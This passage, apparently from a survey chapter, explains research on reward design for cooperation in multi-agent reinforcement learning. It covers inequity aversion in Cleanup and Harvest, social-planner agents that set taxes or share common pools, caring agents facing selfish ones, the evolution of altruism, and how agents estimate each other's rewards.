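uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

where each sum runs over all the other agents. (In the published equation, the last term has eⱼ in both places, which must be a misprint.) Each agent can also observe everyone's running sum.

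They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That guilt weight is much smaller than the 0.4 needed in the prisoner's dilemma, but the penalty recurs at every step until the gap has faded. If γλ is 0.98 and one of five agents eats an apple while the others eat nothing, its guilt penalty starts at 0.05 but adds up to 2.5 before discounting, more than the reward for the apple. With an envy weight of 5, the same apple immediately reduces the reward of each of the other four agents by 1.25.

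### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to have two members consistently clean large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large total. Envy had no such benefit there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined those that ate too much, and the others learned to leave apples to regrow.

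Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what an agent has to do to escape the penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup can narrow the gap fastest by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others. In Harvest, cooperating means holding back, and an agent's lead over the others depends on where the apples are at that moment. Guilt is therefore a noisy signal of how much to eat, whereas a fine arrives just when an agent takes too much. Fines help less in Cleanup because they may push an agent to try something new but don't make cleaning more attractive.

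To test how much timing mattered, the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, and the benefit disappeared. So inequity aversion helps partly by giving a learner an early signal of damage that would otherwise show up much later, and not only by changing which outcomes are best overall.

An argument in their appendix makes this more precise. Over a short stretch of play, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If a fraction x of a large group cooperates, the defector earns (d − c)x more than the group's average. With a guilt weight of B on that lead, defecting is worth d − B(d − c)x, which is less than c when Bx is greater than 1. Guilt can therefore make cooperation attractive in the short run, but only if the weight is above 1 and enough agents already cooperate. A per-step weight as small as 0.05 can do this only if its effect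 accumulates over many steps. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest, which fits the results.

### Levelling down

An agent that is behind can reduce its envy penalty by earning more or by making others earn less. The envy term therefore gives the agent a reason to make better-off agents worse off even when nobody benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

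Suppose two agents have an envy weight of 5. The agent that is behind has a training reward of 6rᵢ − 5rⱼ, where rᵢ is its own reward and rⱼ is its partner's. This rises by 5 for each unit its partner loses and falls by 6 for each unit it loses itself, so the agent will sacrifice up to 5/6 of a unit, or about 0.83, to destroy one unit of its partner's reward. If the agent has 2, its partner has 10, and destroying a unit uses up 0.8, the agent can use everything it has to bring its partner down to 7.5. Both agents then have less, and the gap between them has narrowed only from 8 to 7.5, but the agent's training reward has risen from −38 to −37.5.

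The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 50 points from its target and only 1 from the agent that fires it. When two agents compare their final totals, one with an envy weight of 5 and no guilt gains by firing once its partner is more than 0.2 points ahead. Weaker envy can also make an agent turn down an improvement for both. *Distribution* gives the example of a person who must choose either 0 for herself and 1 for someone else, or 1 for herself and 5 for the other person. With an envy weight of 1/2, these options are worth −0.5 and −1 to her, so she picks the first, which is worse for both.

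Hughes and colleagues observed the same behaviour in trained agents. In a small game called Take apples, two players collect apples in separate rooms, and one room starts with twice as many. The player with fewer can press a button that removes all of the other player's uncollected apples. Selfish agents never pressed it, but envious agents did, even though it gained them no apples.

Guilt is less destructive at moderate weights. An agent that is ahead will give a unit to its partner if β is above 0.5, but will destroy one of its own units only if β is above 1. In two companion games, guilty agents pressed a button to supply the other player with apples more often than selfish agents did. In one of these games, Dictate apples, the apples came from the agent's own store.

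The usual defence of envy is that punishment deters free-riding. An agent that fines anyone who gets ahead makes stripping the field less rewarding, so the others may stop, and everyone may end up with more. The Harvest results support this, because groups with envious agents earned more reward than selfish groups even after subtracting the fines. The fines still took away a lot of reward, and Hughes and colleagues call the process grossly inefficient. They note that people in laboratory games also lose a lot of money by punishing each other.

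The defence works only where being ahead suggests wrongdoing. In Harvest it often does, since the agent with the most apples has usually left the fewest to regrow. In Take apples, the richer player had simply started with more, so there was no wrongdoing to deter. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why fines in Harvest might fall mostly on defectors. An agent that stays away from the one firing also leaves more apples alone, and agents that fire avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation. Both reasons depend on the game's layout and rules, but an envy weight would reduce an agent's reward for having less than others just as much in a game without them. A designer who wants deterrence could instead reward agents for punishing those who break a rule, as a later section describes.

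### An agent with no stake of its own

The agents described so far weigh their own rewards against other people's. A designer can also train an agent whose reward depends only on how a population fares. Economists call such an agent a social planner, and they call the formula that combines everyone's rewards into one number a social welfare function. The designer still has to choose that formula, but no longer has to decide how much weight to give the agent's own reward.

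Total welfare is the sum of everyone's rewards. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is their product. Worst-off welfare is the lowest reward anyone gets, and economists often call it Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. Each puts a different one of these three distributions first:

| Rewards of three people | Total | Nash | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
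| B: 6, 6, 4 | 16 | **144** | 4 |
| C: 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

Total welfare ranks the three outcomes A, B, C, because it counts every point equally, no matter who gets it. Worst-off welfare ranks them C, B, A, because it counts only the reward of whoever gets the least. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's rewards, ranks them B, C, A. Doubling anyone's reward doubles the product, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. If anyone gets nothing, the product is zero however well the others do. Nash welfare also makes little sense when rewards can be negative.

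A planner can't raise any of the three by taking reward from one person and giving it to nobody, which makes them safer than envy in that respect. But worst-off welfare also doesn't fall when someone above the minimum loses reward, so a planner trained on it has no reason to prevent that loss. An agent with a guilt weight of 1 and no envy is indifferent in the same way, because with two agents its training reward is the lower of the two agents' rewards.

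### Planners that set taxes

The best-known early planner, from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), set taxes in a simulated economy where four agents collected wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. The most skilled agent earned 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Each agent trained on its own utility, which rose with its coins and fell with its work. The planner chose tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods, and the revenue was divided equally among the agents. The planner had data on the agents' earnings but not their skill levels.

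The planner's training reward was the change in the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality again runs from 0 to 1. The products for the distributions in the table are 12, 14 and 15, so C again scores highest.

The product is closely related to inequity aversion. It equals the total minus 1/(N − 1) times the sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents. A planner that maximises it is also maximising the sum of the agents' rewards if each agent has a Fehr–Schmidt reward with envy and guilt weights that add up to 1. With four agents, an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, 4/3 if it goes to the second poorest, 2/3 if it goes to the second richest, and nothing if it goes to the richest, as long as the order doesn't change. The richest agent's work therefore raises the score only through what it brings the others in taxes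 and trade.

Because the planner and agents learn at the same time, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the agents to many random tax rates before the planner began to settle on its own rates.

The trained planner's tax rates scored 16 per cent higher on equality times productivity than rates from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which uses the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. Part of the gain came through trade, as the most skilled agent bought more of its materials from poorer agents under the planner's rates and collected less itself. The planner kept its advantage even though the agents learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low income.

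The comparison slightly favours the planner, because the Saez formula doesn't aim at equality times productivity. A second version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) also trained a planner on the agents' average utility, with extra weight on those with low incomes, which is closer to the aim given to the Saez formula. The gain was 8 per cent on that measure and 12 per cent on equality times productivity. In a one-step economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the planner's tax rates almost matched the formula's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function chosen and could change if people respond in ways the simulation leaves out.

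People responded in ways the simulated agents had not. In the 2020 work, Zheng and colleagues recruited paid participants online to play in groups of four under different tax systems. The researchers removed trading because they found no usable interface for it, and scaled down the income brackets because people produced less. Participants often blocked each other from resources or trapped each other in corners. One of the planner's tax schedules did about as well as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, so the 16 per cent advantage did not carry over. But it did significantly better than all the alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to the poorest players.

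Researchers have since varied both the planner and the workers. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planner sets taxes for four learning agents without seeing their skills. The paper reports a better balance of equality and productivity than a rival method, which raised equality but greatly reduced output. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets seven tax rates for 100 simulated workers, which are also language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner achieved a better social outcome than the Saez rates. All three papers evaluate their planners on simulated workers, so they don't address the problem that the human trial exposed.

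### A planner that wins votes

A designer can reward a planner for rules that people vote for, instead of choosing a welfare function. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a four-player investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the planner divided it. If the planner divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so everyone is tempted to keep their coins.

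The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained the planner to win the networks' votes. New groups of people played under the planner's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The planner's rule won 66 per cent of the vote against equal shares and 61 per cent against payouts proportional to the coins a player put in. It won 54.5 per cent against a rule that rewarded players for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but had no reliable lead when starting amounts were most unequal. It also won 63 per cent against human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid according to the votes they won.

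The rule it had found paid people according to the fraction of their own funds they contributed, which favoured poorer players who gave generously. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

A planner rewarded for votes could win by serving three players at the expense of the fourth. Koster and colleagues trained another planner with simulated players who maximised their own earnings, and when starting amounts were unequal, it learned to neglect the richest player and pay mainly the other three. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, the whole group earned less, and 57 per cent of participants preferred the original planner. The richest player had some protection because the others needed their money, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority over a minority,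 and they suggest adding safeguards for minorities to the planner's objective.

### Sharing a common pool among people

The most extensive trial with people so far used total welfare as the reward. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner control of a pool of 200 units. In each round, it allocated units to four players, who could keep them or return some. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never exceed 200, and once empty it stayed empty. The planner's training reward was the total number of units the players kept over the whole game.

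If the planner hands out all 200 units each round, the players together must return about 143 to refill the pool and can keep the other 57. But if the planner always shares equally, a player who keeps its entire 50 gains about 36 units immediately and lowers its own next allocation by only 12.5. Allocating in proportion to what each player last returned removes this temptation, but a player who returns nothing in one round then receives nothing and can't start contributing again.

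Both problems appeared when 160 groups played games of up to 40 rounds. Only 5 per cent of games with equal sharing lasted to the end. Under proportional sharing, 60 per cent lasted, but never with all four players still active. Under the trained planner, 65 per cent lasted, and more than half of those still had all four players active. The players kept about two and a half times as much in total as under proportional sharing, which was the best of the simple rules. Rewards were more equal, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 means equal shares) of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4.

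The planner shared more equally when the pool was full and became stricter when it ran low. When players returned too little, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Nothing in its training reward favoured equality, but including everyone raised the total because players with no units can't add to the pool.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this. It gives each player a mixture of an equal share and a proportional share, with a weight of (R/200)²² on the equal share, where R is the size of the pool. With 200 units, the rule shares everything equally. With 190, the weight on equal shares is about 32 per cent, and with 150 it is close to zero. In a new experiment, the rule produced about as much for the players as the trained planner did, and distributed it more equally. A retrained planner later produced a larger total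 than the rule but again distributed it less equally, as one would expect from an agent for which equality is only a means to a larger total.

Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they thought was fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. But the researchers explained how the simple rule worked, while they told players under the trained planner only that it was meant to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained to them. The participants all came from Britain and the United States. The planner also set how much each of them could take, whereas people who share a fishery or a forest usually decide that for themselves.

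*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the problem to networks. Each simulated individual has a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so those with many neighbours take part in many pools. Individuals can cooperate by contributing only if they have a minimum stock of resources, which increases with their number of neighbours. Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero, while proportional sharing kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few individuals have most of the links, a trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

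Like Koster and colleagues, they turned what the planner had learned into simpler rules. The rule for unequal networks protects individuals with few links from poverty, rewards those in the middle for contributing, and redistributes from the most connected. Human players might resent a rule that treats well-connected people differently, but the individuals in this model can't, because they change their behaviour according to a fixed formula based on payoffs.

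## How caring agents fare among selfish ones

A planner can stop paying people who contribute nothing, but an agent that simply cares about its partner cannot, so how well it does depends on whether the partner cares in return.

### When concern is circular

The welfare weights described earlier apply to the other agent's own reward, such as the apples it has eaten. An agent could instead care about the other's total satisfaction, which includes whatever satisfaction the other gets from caring about the first agent. If U₁ and U₂ are the two training rewards, then

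U₁ = r₁ + w₁U₂

U₂ = r₂ + w₂U₁

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the agents' own rewards are 3 and 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = 3 + 0.5(1 + 0.5U₁) = 3.5 + 0.25U₁, so U₁ = 3.5/0.75, or about 4.67. Then U₂ = 1 + 0.5 × 4.67, or about 3.33.

In general, U₁ = (r₁ + w₁r₂)/(1 − w₁w₂). With positive weights, this makes sense only if their product is below 1. If both weights are 1, every trip around the loop adds as much as the last one, and the totals grow without limit. If both are 2, the formula gives −5/3 and −7/3, and both agents' satisfaction would fall whenever either ate an apple. Theodore Bergstrom studied the condition for larger groups in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999). When all agents give one another the same weight, each agent's weights must add up to less than 1, so in a group of five, each weight must be below 1/4.

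With two agents, circular concern doesn't change how an agent ranks outcomes. U₁ is r₁ + w₁r₂ multiplied by a positive number, so the ranking is the same as with an ordinary welfare weight of w₁. With three agents, an agent can give weight to the reward of another it doesn't care about directly. If A cares about B and B cares about C, both with a weight of 0.5, A gives C's own reward a weight of 0.25. Circular concern would also distort the totals of a planner that added up satisfactions. If two agents care about each other with weights of 0.9, own rewards of 3 and 1 give satisfactions of about 20.5 and 19.5, so the planner would count the pair ten times as much as two selfish agents with the same apples.

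Two agents can also defer to each other so much that neither gets anything. Suppose an apple lies between them, and they decide at the same moment whether to reach for it. If both reach, they split it, and if neither does, it rots. Selfish agents both reach and split it. Suppose instead that each agent counts only its partner's reward. If the partner reaches, the agent does better to hold back, because the partner then gets the whole apple. If the partner holds back, the partner gets nothing whatever the agent does. So both hold back, and the apple rots.

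Weaker concern can also waste apples, but only if both agents value the partner's reward above their own. With welfare weights of 3, for example, there is an equilibrium in which each agent reaches half the time and a quarter of the apples rot. When the weights are below 1, as they must be for an equal pair's circular sums to converge, each agent does better by reaching, whatever the partner does.

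### One-sided concern

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with a welfare weight above 2/3 always cooperates. A selfish partner defects and earns 5 points per round, while the caring agent earns nothing. The pair earns more in total than it would from mutual defection, but the selfish partner gets all of that gain, plus the 1 point the caring agent would have earned.

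*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) simulates this game over 100 rounds. Its agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent picks the actions it expects to bring preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Each agent predicts its partner's next move from past play, then weights its own expected payoff by 1 − λ and its partner's by λ. λ is the partner's share, which Peysakhovich and Lerer called α. Because λ is fixed, the simulations show how agents with a given degree of concern behave, not whether training would produce that concern.

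When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose from 20 per cent of rounds at λ = 0.3 to 53 per cent at 0.4, 83 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.7. The rise was steepest near 0.4, the share at which cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile. It was gradual because the agents chose with some randomness.

Selfish agents exploited caring ones. Agents with λ = 0.6 cooperated with each other in 95 per cent of rounds, but when one of them met a selfish agent, it earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner, close to the largest possible gap of 5. Predicting the partner's moves did not protect the caring agent. Against a partner that always defected, it forecast the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway, because under its formula 5 points for the partner are worth 3 to the agent, while mutual defection is worth only 1.

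Selfish agents that modelled their partners in the same way never cooperated with each other, so prediction without concern was not enough. The results for milder inequality are harder to trust. For an agent at 0.2 whose partner is at 0.7, one analysis in the paper gives mutual cooperation in 49 per cent of rounds, and another gives 2 per cent for what appears to be the same pairing.

### Concern that depends on the partner's conduct

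Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ respond to how the partner behaves, but they did not build such an agent. In a simple version, the agent has a welfare weight of 1 in the first round and after every round in which its partner cooperated, and 0 after every round in which its partner defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent copies its partner's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. The table shows the left-hand agent's own reward over 100 rounds.

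| | Partner always defects | Partner always cares | Partner cares conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 100 | 500 | 104 |
| **Always cares** | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| **Cares conditionally** | 99 | 300 | 300 |

Against a defector, an agent with conditional concern loses 1 point, while one with unconditional concern loses 100. The main weakness of conditional concern is how it responds to mistakes. If one of two conditional agents defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns exploiting each other. Each then averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another accident breaks the cycle.

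A conditional agent can also give its partner a reason to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with λ = 0.3 with a tit-for-tat player. The agent cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it considered only the current round, and 95 per cent when it planned over two rounds. With the longer planning, its own reward rose from an average of 2.37 to 2.93. Planning ahead had the opposite effect when the partner was another agent with the same λ, because that partner hardly responded to what the agent did.

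In a game like Cleanup, no single action is labelled as cooperation, so an agent first has to work out whether its partner's conduct helped. Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, propose a method called LASE, in which each agent gives away part of its reward to partners that have helped it. With N agents, the fraction that agent i gives to agent j is

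(value of what happened − value expected from j) / ((N − 1) × (best value − worst value))

All these values are agent i's estimates of its own future reward. The expected value is an average over the actions j might have taken, weighted by how likely agent i thought each one was. The best and worst values are the estimates for the most and least helpful of those actions. The other agents' actions stay fixed, as in the COMA method described earlier, but here an agent measures how a partner's action affected its own reward, while COMA measures how an agent's own action affected the team's reward.

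Suppose one of two agents in Cleanup estimates its return as 10 if its partner cleans and 2 if its partner does not, and assigns equal probability to each. Its expected return is 6. If the partner cleans, the fraction of reward to share is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, so the agent gives its partner half of its reward for that step. If the partner does not clean, the fraction is negative, and LASE sets it to zero.

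If the agent had expected its partner to clean with probability 0.9, the fraction would have been only 0.1. The fraction shrinks as help becomes more expected, so an agent that predicted its partner well would give almost nothing to one that helped reliably. Kong and colleagues also tested a version that treats all the partner's actions as equally likely, which avoids this problem. It produced larger gifts and performed only slightly worse.

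The gift gives the recipient a stake in the giver's reward. The giver's own training reward falls by the amount of the gift and doesn't rise with the recipient's welfare, although the method is called empathy. A cleaner that receives a third of a collector's reward gains when the collector eats, much as if it gave the collector's welfare a weight of 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents must give more than 2/5 of their reward to a partner that cooperates, each does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

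Pairs of LASE agents learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary selfish learners learned to defect. In a version of Cleanup with four agents, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and ate nothing, but the other three shared their reward with it. Equality was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward, though those agents earned more overall. Kong and colleagues show this division of labour for only one training run.

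When a single LASE agent played with three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to clean. An agent trained on the group's total reward, put in the same position, did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing, while the group earned about as much as it did with LASE. With partners that followed fixed rules, the LASE agent gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always collected apples. But the size of a gift depends only on what the partner did for the giver, so LASE would also reward a partner that helped the giver by harming somebody else.

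### Buying cooperation

LASE fixes the rule for giving in advance, whereas LIO, which Yang and colleagues published in 2020, lets each agent learn what rewards to give others. The giver estimates how a gift would change what the recipient learns to do and how that change would affect the giver's own reward, then adjusts its giving accordingly.

An agent can pay another to cooperate without caring about it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent can defect and offer its partner slightly more than 1 point to cooperate. The partner accepts because it would get only 1 by defecting too. The payer keeps almost 4 points, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, while the partner is barely better off than if both had defected. Payments can therefore get an agent to cooperate without making the result fair.

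That calculation assumes that payments come out of the payer's own reward. According to Kong and colleagues, LIO's payments don't, so they add reward to the group and change the game. They also found that LIO did poorly in all four of their grid games and that its payments had to be scaled by hand, but they were comparing LIO with their own method.

### Whether concern survives selection

A designer can decide how much an agent cares about others. But if agents that earn more reward are copied more often, as in evolution or when a developer keeps the best performers, selfish agents may replace caring ones.

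Suppose an act takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 3. When two altruists meet, they earn 2 points each, and two selfish agents earn nothing. When an altruist meets a selfish agent, the altruist loses 1 point and the selfish agent gains 3. If agents meet at random, only once, and know nothing about each other, a selfish agent earns 1 point more than an altruist would against the same partner, so altruism dies out. It survives only in models that change at least one of these conditions.

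### Meeting the same partner again

In *Learning to Cooperate*, the biologists Dridi and Akçay (2018) kept random matching but had each pair play the same kind of game for many rounds. Each individual inherits four numbers, one for each outcome, and uses them as rewards while it learns by trial and error. The game's actual payoffs determine how many offspring each individual has. In this model, a pair can settle on an outcome such as mutual cooperation only if both partners find it rewarding.

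In one analysis, purely other-regarding individuals found any outcome rewarding if their partner gained, so they learned to cooperate even with partners that exploited them. Each of the three rival types could invade a population of these individuals. The other-regarding individuals survived only in mixed populations with conditional cooperators that cooperated with them more often than with each other.

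Conditional cooperators find mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant. They learn to defect against selfish partners and sometimes learn to cooperate with each other, so they could always invade a selfish population. Selfish rewards also succeeded. When all four reward values could evolve freely, the population still spent 15 to 20 per cent of the time with rewards that favoured defection.

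Shortening the games from 150 rounds to 50 made little difference. With only 10 rounds, selfish rewards were the most common at every ratio of benefit to cost. Conditional cooperators need time to learn to defect against a selfish partner, and in a short game they don't have enough.

The success of conditional cooperators is weak evidence that selection favours concern for others. An agent that cares only about its own payoff also finds mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant, since in the example above the first earns it 2 points and the second loses it 1. Dridi and Akçay therefore ran a second set of simulations, in which the inherited reward depended on both partners' payoffs. The plain welfare weight on the partner's payoff was negative on average.

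A different kind of concern did evolve when the benefit of cooperation was large enough compared with its cost: a positive weight on the product of the two payoffs (shifted to avoid negative numbers). This made the partner's gain count for more when the individual was also doing well. Individuals cooperated more often overall, but often while their partner was defecting, and mutual cooperation still didn't become more common.

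### Meeting the right partners

Altruists do better if they tend to meet each other. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability k and a random member of the population otherwise. An altruist's chance of receiving the 3 points is then higher than a selfish agent's by k, so it receives 3k more points on average. Altruism spreads if 3k is greater than the 1 point an altruist gives up, that is, if k is above 1/3.

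*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) found a similar need for grouping in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a small neural network that turned every player's recent rewards into an extra reward. The agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, while the networks evolved in a population of 50 agents. The researchers drew five agents from this population for each game. Without the networks, groups earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

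When each agent had its own network and the groups were random, the networks tended to evolve selfishly, so they made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. When the researchers instead grouped agents with others that had been about as cooperative, the networks led to very high rewards. This grouping without the networks did no better than the baseline.

In the third design, all five agents in a game used the same network, and networks reproduced according to the whole group's reward. This worked as well as grouping cooperators together, even when the groups were random. It also matched the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand. In Cleanup, the evolved network rewarded an agent when other agents got rewards. The network for Harvest was more complex, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from eating too much.

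Both successful designs mostly keep caring agents away from selfish ones. The researchers grouped agents by how cooperative they were, using data from inside the simulation. They counted the steps an agent spent cleaning or, in Harvest, measured how far its reward fell below the group's average. Agents in these games would not normally have this information, and the Harvest measure would also count an agent as cooperative if it was just bad at finding apples. When a group shares a network, no agent in it can have a more selfish social reward than the others. A company could arrange this if it controlled every agent, but not if its agent had to deal with other companies' agents. Wang and colleagues also gave the networks perfect information about everyone's rewards, which real agents would have to estimate.

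### Letting others see the concern

Concern can pay even in a single meeting if the partner sees it and responds. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which two agents each choose an amount of effort. If agent i chooses aᵢ and its partner chooses aⱼ, agent i's own reward is

aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ)

where m is a constant and κ sets how much each agent's effort helps the other, or harms it if κ is negative. Take κ = 0.5 and m = 1. The first row below describes two selfish agents. In the second and third rows, the first agent has a welfare weight of 1/3 and the second is selfish.

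| First agent's concern | First agent's effort | Second agent's effort | First agent's own reward | Second agent's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Visible | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| Hidden | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.441 | 0.463 |

When a selfish partner can see that an agent cares about its reward, the caring agent works harder and the partner responds by working harder too. The partner gains more from this than the caring agent does, but the caring agent still earns more than it would if it were selfish. If the partner can't see that the agent cares and keeps its effort at 0.667, caring lowers the agent's own reward.

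Economists had already shown that the only evolutionarily stable welfare weight in this game is κ/(2 − κ), which is 1/3 here. Two agents with that weight earn 0.469 each. When κ is −0.5, the stable weight is −0.2, so selection favours spite, and both agents earn slightly less than they would if both were selfish.

That result assumes that every agent works out its best response to its partner's preferences. An agent could instead commit to a fixed effort, whatever its partner wants. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once such agents are possible, concern for others is no longer the only outcome that can last. If the computation needed to find a best response lowers an agent's payoff at all, the only stable strategy in a single game is the fixed effort that two selfish agents would choose.

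Selection can favour concern again when agents play several games, because an agent that commits to fixed efforts may need a separate number for each game, whereas an agent with a welfare weight can use the same weight in all of them. In simulations with two games, agents that worked out their best responses took over when the penalty for each extra number was large enough, and they evolved altruism or spite if the effects of effort were strong enough. But this penalty had to be 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out a best response. The researchers accept that this may look unrealistic, but reply that the ability to work out best responses is a one-off burden, while learning a separate habit for each situation is a recurring one.

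Whether altruism or spite evolved depended on the mix of games. When helpful and harmful effects were equally strong and equally common, the population became mildly altruistic. When harmful effects were strong and helpful ones weak, making about one in ten games harmful produced almost as much spite as making most of them harmful.

According to an older argument, a population stuck in such a wasteful state could not last, because newcomers could imitate the residents while cooperating among themselves. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that these newcomers would be at a disadvantage because their strategy is more complex. They show that this disadvantage stops the newcomers from spreading in a single game, and conjecture that the same holds across several games.

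Dridi and Akçay's model assumes that agents know each other's preferences. They argue that agents can learn these preferences by meeting repeatedly, but accept that agents often have reasons to send false signals. According to earlier theory they review, when agents meet only once and lack this knowledge, selection leads back to agents that care only about their own success.

Even visible concern does not protect an agent in every game. In the effort game with positive κ, a selfish agent does best by working harder when its partner works harder. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it does best by defecting, even when its partner is certain to cooperate.

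## How an agent can tell how another is doing

An agent that cares about its partner also has to know how the partner is doing. In most of the simulations described so far, the program gives each agent the others' rewards, which it can do because it runs all the agents. Outside a simulation, a reward is a number inside one agent's learning software, and Mohamed and colleagues point out that makers of rival driverless cars have no reason to share their cars' rewards with one another. People have no such number to report. So when agents learn to cooperate in a simulation that gives them everyone's rewards, that doesn't show they could learn to cooperate without them.

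Estimating how another agent is doing is a separate problem from caring about it. Psychologists call the first cognitive empathy and the second motivational empathy. In the training reward uᵢ = rᵢ + w·r̂ⱼ, the estimate r̂ⱼ stands in for the partner's real reward, and the welfare weight w sets how much the agent cares about it. The selfish agents in the previous section modeled their partners but didn't help them. An agent with a large w and a poor estimate will try hard to help its partner but give it the wrong thing.

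### Imagining oneself in the other's place

The simplest estimate comes from the agent's own experience. If falling off a ledge is bad for one robot, it is probably bad for another. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built this idea into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action an agent could take. After every move, their program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and its partner have swapped places. The agent's ordinary network estimates how good that state would be for the agent itself. A second network, which chooses the actions, then learns to predict

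s·(r + γ·V_own) + (1 − s)·γ·V_swapped

Here r is the agent's own reward, V_own is the value of its next position, V_swapped is the value of its partner's next position as the agent would experience it, and s is a selfishness weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and two moves each earn the agent 1 point. The first leads the agent to a position worth 10 and its partner to one worth 2. The second leads them to positions worth 9 and 8. A selfish agent (s = 1) prefers the first move, by 10 to 9.1. An agent with s = 0.5 prefers the second, by 8.15 to 5.9.

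In one test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for each step it survived, so it learned that collisions were bad for it. Less selfish robots (those with a lower s) also harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because harming the cat removed the only danger on the grid.

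In the other test, a robot and a human figure collected nine batteries, each worth 0.1 less to its collector than the one before. A robot's fifth battery was thus worth 0.6 to it, while a first battery was worth 1 to the human. Equality was highest at s = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human. Each result is an average of only five runs, and the researchers hand-wrote the swapping procedure, which also let the robot imagine the cat's surroundings when the cat was out of sight.

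### Learning a model of one's own reward

Mohamed and colleagues replaced the swap with a learned model. Each agent trains a reward model, f, to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same model to another agent's experience:

r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, o′ⱼ)

where oⱼ and o′ⱼ are agent j's observations before and after its action aⱼ. The result is what agent i would have earned in j's place, which the researchers call a self-referenced estimate. It equals j's actual reward only if the model is accurate and the same events are worth the same to both. An agent that spends all its time cleaning might forget what eating an apple is worth, so each agent also retrains on a store of up to 2,048 past experiences in which it received a reward or penalty.

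This removes the need to see others' rewards, but during training each agent still receives all of the others' observations and actions, whereas a person watching someone else sees them only from the outside.

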